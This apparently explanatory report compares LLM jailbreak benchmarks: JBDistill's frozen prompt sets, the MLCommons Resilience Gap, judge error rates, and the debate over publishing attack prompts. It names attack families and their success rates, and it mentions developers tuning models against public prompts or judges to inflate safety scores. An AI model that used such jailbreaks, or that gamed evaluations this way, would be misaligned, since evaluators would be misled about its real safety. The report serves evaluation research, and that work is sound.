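By the usual measure, the rule that produced the 81.8% figure does no better than random selection. It drops 45 of the 200 requests and uses its 500 prompts on the other 155, which are presumably easier. It is also the worst at distinguishing between models, because a prompt that jailbreaks nearly every model can't show which one is safer. Choosing the best prompts for each request is 8.5 points less effective but gives a better test for most purposes.

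### How well the prompts carry over

Zhang and colleagues also ran the 500 highest-scoring prompts on a wider group of 13 unseen models, including larger, newer and commercial ones. The prompts did better on ten of these models than their average on the four models used to select them. They write that the prompts' success rate was above 60% on every unseen model, including OpenAI's o1.

A separate table in the paper contradicts this. It lists Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with extra training against jailbreaks, as an unseen model with a success rate of 7.0%. If that model is one of the ten behind the 81.8%, the other nine average about 90%. The prompts therefore seem to work very well on unseen models with ordinary safety training and badly on at least one with a different kind of defence. A new attack aimed at that defence would be needed to tell whether it is strong in general or only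 stops prompts written without it in mind.

The prompts show little bias against the model families used to select them. When the team rebuilt the set without the Llama models, success rates on two other Llama models changed by 0.2 and 1.4 points. The team also built a new set that shared no prompts with the original. Across ten models, the two sets disagreed on the order of only four of the 45 pairs (a rank correlation of 0.82). This is good evidence that a team can replace a worn-out set without changing the ranking much, although the success rates could still shift.

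Most of the cost comes at the start. Zhang and colleagues shortened one attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, because even half of its original search would have taken more than seven days on an A100 graphics processor. Once the prompts are frozen, testing each new target takes only 500 calls. These cost about $5 with 1,000-token answers at the prices in the earlier worked example, plus about $1 for a commercial judge. A PAIR-style search could make 9,000 target calls for half as many harmful requests.

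The set was still built partly with a commercial model. The four models attacked during construction are open-weight, but GPT-4 wrote some of the PAP prompts, and PAP was the most effective of the four attacks on its own. It is unclear how close to 81.8% the method would get with only open-weight attacker models. The reliance on GPT-4 would affect a team that wanted to rebuild the same set after OpenAI had withdrawn the model, but it doesn't affect anyone who reuses the finished prompts.

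Zhang and colleagues also made a multi-turn version, which was up to 78.1% effective. Freezing a conversation is more awkward than freezing a prompt, because the stored text includes replies from the model used to develop the attack. A new target receives these replies as if it had written them. For one attack, the team found no clear difference between conversations developed on the target and those developed on another model. But multi-turn attacks are strong because they react to the target's replies, and a stored conversation can't do that.

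### MLCommons v1.0 and the Resilience Gap

Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight systems because providers of commercial models may forbid adversarial testing in their terms of service and may keep the prompts they receive, which would expose a private test set.

Research on open-weight models can still depend on companies. One study selected ten models hosted by Together AI, but had to leave out two when the company changed its catalogue shortly afterwards. Both models' weights still exist, so someone with enough hardware could add them later.

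The benchmark begins with 264 plain requests, called seed prompts, with 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Each system receives every seed in its plain form and again in versions rewritten by known single-turn jailbreaks. The Resilience Gap (RG) compares the two:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack),

where NVR, the non-violating rate, is the share of answers that the judges consider safe. A system with 90% safe answers to the plain seeds and 75% to the rewritten ones has a gap of 15 points. Measuring the baseline is a real improvement on a bare ASR, which gives a jailbreak credit for requests that the target would have answered anyway.

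Across the eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but it used different systems, seeds, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap does not show whether models have become safer.

The 18.65% is an average over attacks that vary widely in strength. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time, while several other categories stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%. A real attacker would use the most effective attacks and try more than once. If eleven tries each had an independent 18.65% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 90% of requests. Tries are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower than 90%, but it could still be far above 18.65%.

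### Why some gaps are negative

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A system may fail to decode a disguised request and reply harmlessly. It may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the content. The judges may fail to understand an unsafe answer in an unusual format. The results can't show which of these explanations apply.

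Averaging can also produce a negative gap by itself. Suppose a system answers 10% of the plain requests unsafely. One attack raises this to 40%, and ten weak attacks each lower it to 5%. The average across the eleven attacks is 8.2%, so the gap is −1.8 points, even though one attack works very well. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that a system resists jailbreaks. Results for each system and attack would reveal such a case, but MLCommons doesn't publish them.

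Small samples add to the uncertainty. Each system's baseline comes from 264 answers, so a rate near 11% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B may not differ from zero. In the violent-crime category, the 1.56% baseline represents three answers out of 192.

The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, a result Maple and colleagues rightly call preliminary. The boundary between small and large systems is 31 billion parameters, and they count Gemma 4 31B as large. Moving it to the smaller group would lower that group's mean gap to below 16 points.

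### Judges that mark safe answers as unsafe

A group of language models classified the answers as safe or unsafe. On answers that people had labelled, it misclassified 16.4% of the unsafe ones and 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons considers the first error more dangerous and had tuned the group to avoid it, which tends to make the second more common.

The human labels also have limits, because a single person labelled 819 of the answers. Nine people independently labelled the other 40, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict.

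The judges' error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judges had marked 37.9% of all safe answers as unsafe, the measured rate of unsafe answers would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe systems. It was 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The labelled answers must have been harder to judge than the typical benchmark answer, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. So nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results, and the size of the error in the 7.57-point gap is unknown.

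If odd formats cause false alarms, some of the measured rise under attack comes from judge error, but if the judges miss disguised unsafe answers, the true rise is larger than measured. Maple and colleagues consider the judges stable enough to compare systems, but they accept that the errors may differ between systems and attacks.

The judges may also have influenced the choice of seeds. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve systems and kept those for which the judges marked at least two answers as unsafe. It then favoured prompts with the largest number of safe answers, and two people made the final choice. A prompt could easily pass this filter if the judges tend to mark its harmless answers as unsafe.

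MLCommons does not disclose which models did the judging, and it names only one model that wrote attack prompts, Qwen2.5-7B. Outsiders can confirm that the targets have open weights, but they cannot confirm that the benchmark as a whole is independent of commercial models. Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the eight targets. The team noticed this overlap after the test and kept the results but warned that Qwen's gap may be too large.

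### Public replication and the risk of misuse

Chao and colleagues disagree with Maple and colleagues about whether to publish attack prompts. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines can find most of the information the prompts elicit, and that developers can make models safer by training on the prompts.

MLCommons withholds its prompts, its attack code and the names of the attacks. Maple and colleagues worry most about attacks that work on many models, or on open-weight models, which no developer can patch once people have downloaded them. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm.

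Their other reason is that a developer can train a model on public prompts, or tune it against a public judge, and so improve its score without making it any safer in general. Chao and colleagues hoped for this kind of training, but it would make their prompts unreliable as a test.

Both arguments have some force, but they apply to different material. The misuse argument for secrecy is weak for a well-known jailbreak with public code, though the worry about training remains. The risk of misuse is enough to justify withholding a new attack that works on downloaded models. Publishing the judge's name and instructions would help criminals very little, and its error rates are high enough that outsiders have good reason to want to examine it.

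No one can repeat the MLCommons test from the publication alone, because MLCommons keeps the prompts, answers and scoring records secret. It offers access to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, which so far has included a review of the attack code by a member organisation. Such a review can find mistakes, but a consortium member is less independent than a team that MLCommons did not choose. Maple and colleagues themselves could not always reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers, which illustrates how much outsiders need the details.

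MLCommons also withholds individual systems' results for each hazard, because it can't yet give margins of error that include the judges' mistakes. It expects to publish only pooled results for weapons of mass harm. But child-safety experts advised that figures for each system on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons plans to release those figures once they are reliable enough.

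Benchmark developers can compromise between full publication and permanent secrecy. MLCommons could publish each prompt set when replacing it, leaving out the most dangerous categories. A group that uses JBDistill could publish its method and keep the current prompts private, since other teams could generate their own set and compare rankings.

### What stored prompts can and can't measure

Critics of frozen benchmarks object that stored prompts become less effective over time, as GCG's did when their success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, and that developers can train against them. They also argue that even new prompts give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because the benchmark tests no other prompts.

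Frozen prompts give only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and for Llama-2 that bound was very low. GCG, PAIR and a popular handwritten jailbreak succeeded on at most 3% of JailbreakBench's requests. In April 2024, a newer attack that adapts its prompts by random search reached 90% on the same weights. A benchmark made only of prompts from the three older attacks would still have shown the model as almost unbreakable.

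These objections are correct, but they count against only one use of a frozen set, certifying that a model is safe. Zhang and colleagues say that JBDistill does not replace red teaming. A frozen set is useful for testing whether two models, or two versions of one model, respond differently to identical input. An adaptive attack can't test this cleanly, because it generates different prompts for each target and may use a different number of tries. It is better suited to measuring how hard a model is to break now. Its success rate, like a frozen set's, is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, especially when the attacker model is weak, but it is usually more informative.

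The table shows that running both tests on an old and a new version of a model is much more informative than running either test alone.

| Stored prompts | Adaptive attack, same attacker and budget | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| success falls | success falls | better safeguards, or a target that is now too capable for the attacker |
| success falls | no change | the developer blocked the stored prompts or trained on them |
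| no change | success falls | the new version resists refinement better, but old weaknesses remain |

A newly generated prompt set can help detect whether a model was trained on the old one. Suppose two sets made in the same way had equal success rates on older models, but on a new model the public set succeeds 20% of the time and the fresh set 60%. The new model has probably learned the old prompts. This check costs far less than running an adaptive attack on every target, because the team generates the new set only once.

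### What a study should record

Another team can make these comparisons only if the original study keeps its model snapshots, call dates, settings, query budget, prompts and raw answers. Some details are easy to leave out:

- the snapshots of the models that wrote prompts while the benchmark was being built
- the maximum answer length, which JailbreakBench sets to 150 tokens by default
- refusals by the attacker and the judge, and the target's refusals of harmless requests
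- whether the success rate counts prompts or requests
- who holds any withheld prompts and answers, and how to apply for access
- the judge's version, with its error rates on human-labelled answers from the same test.
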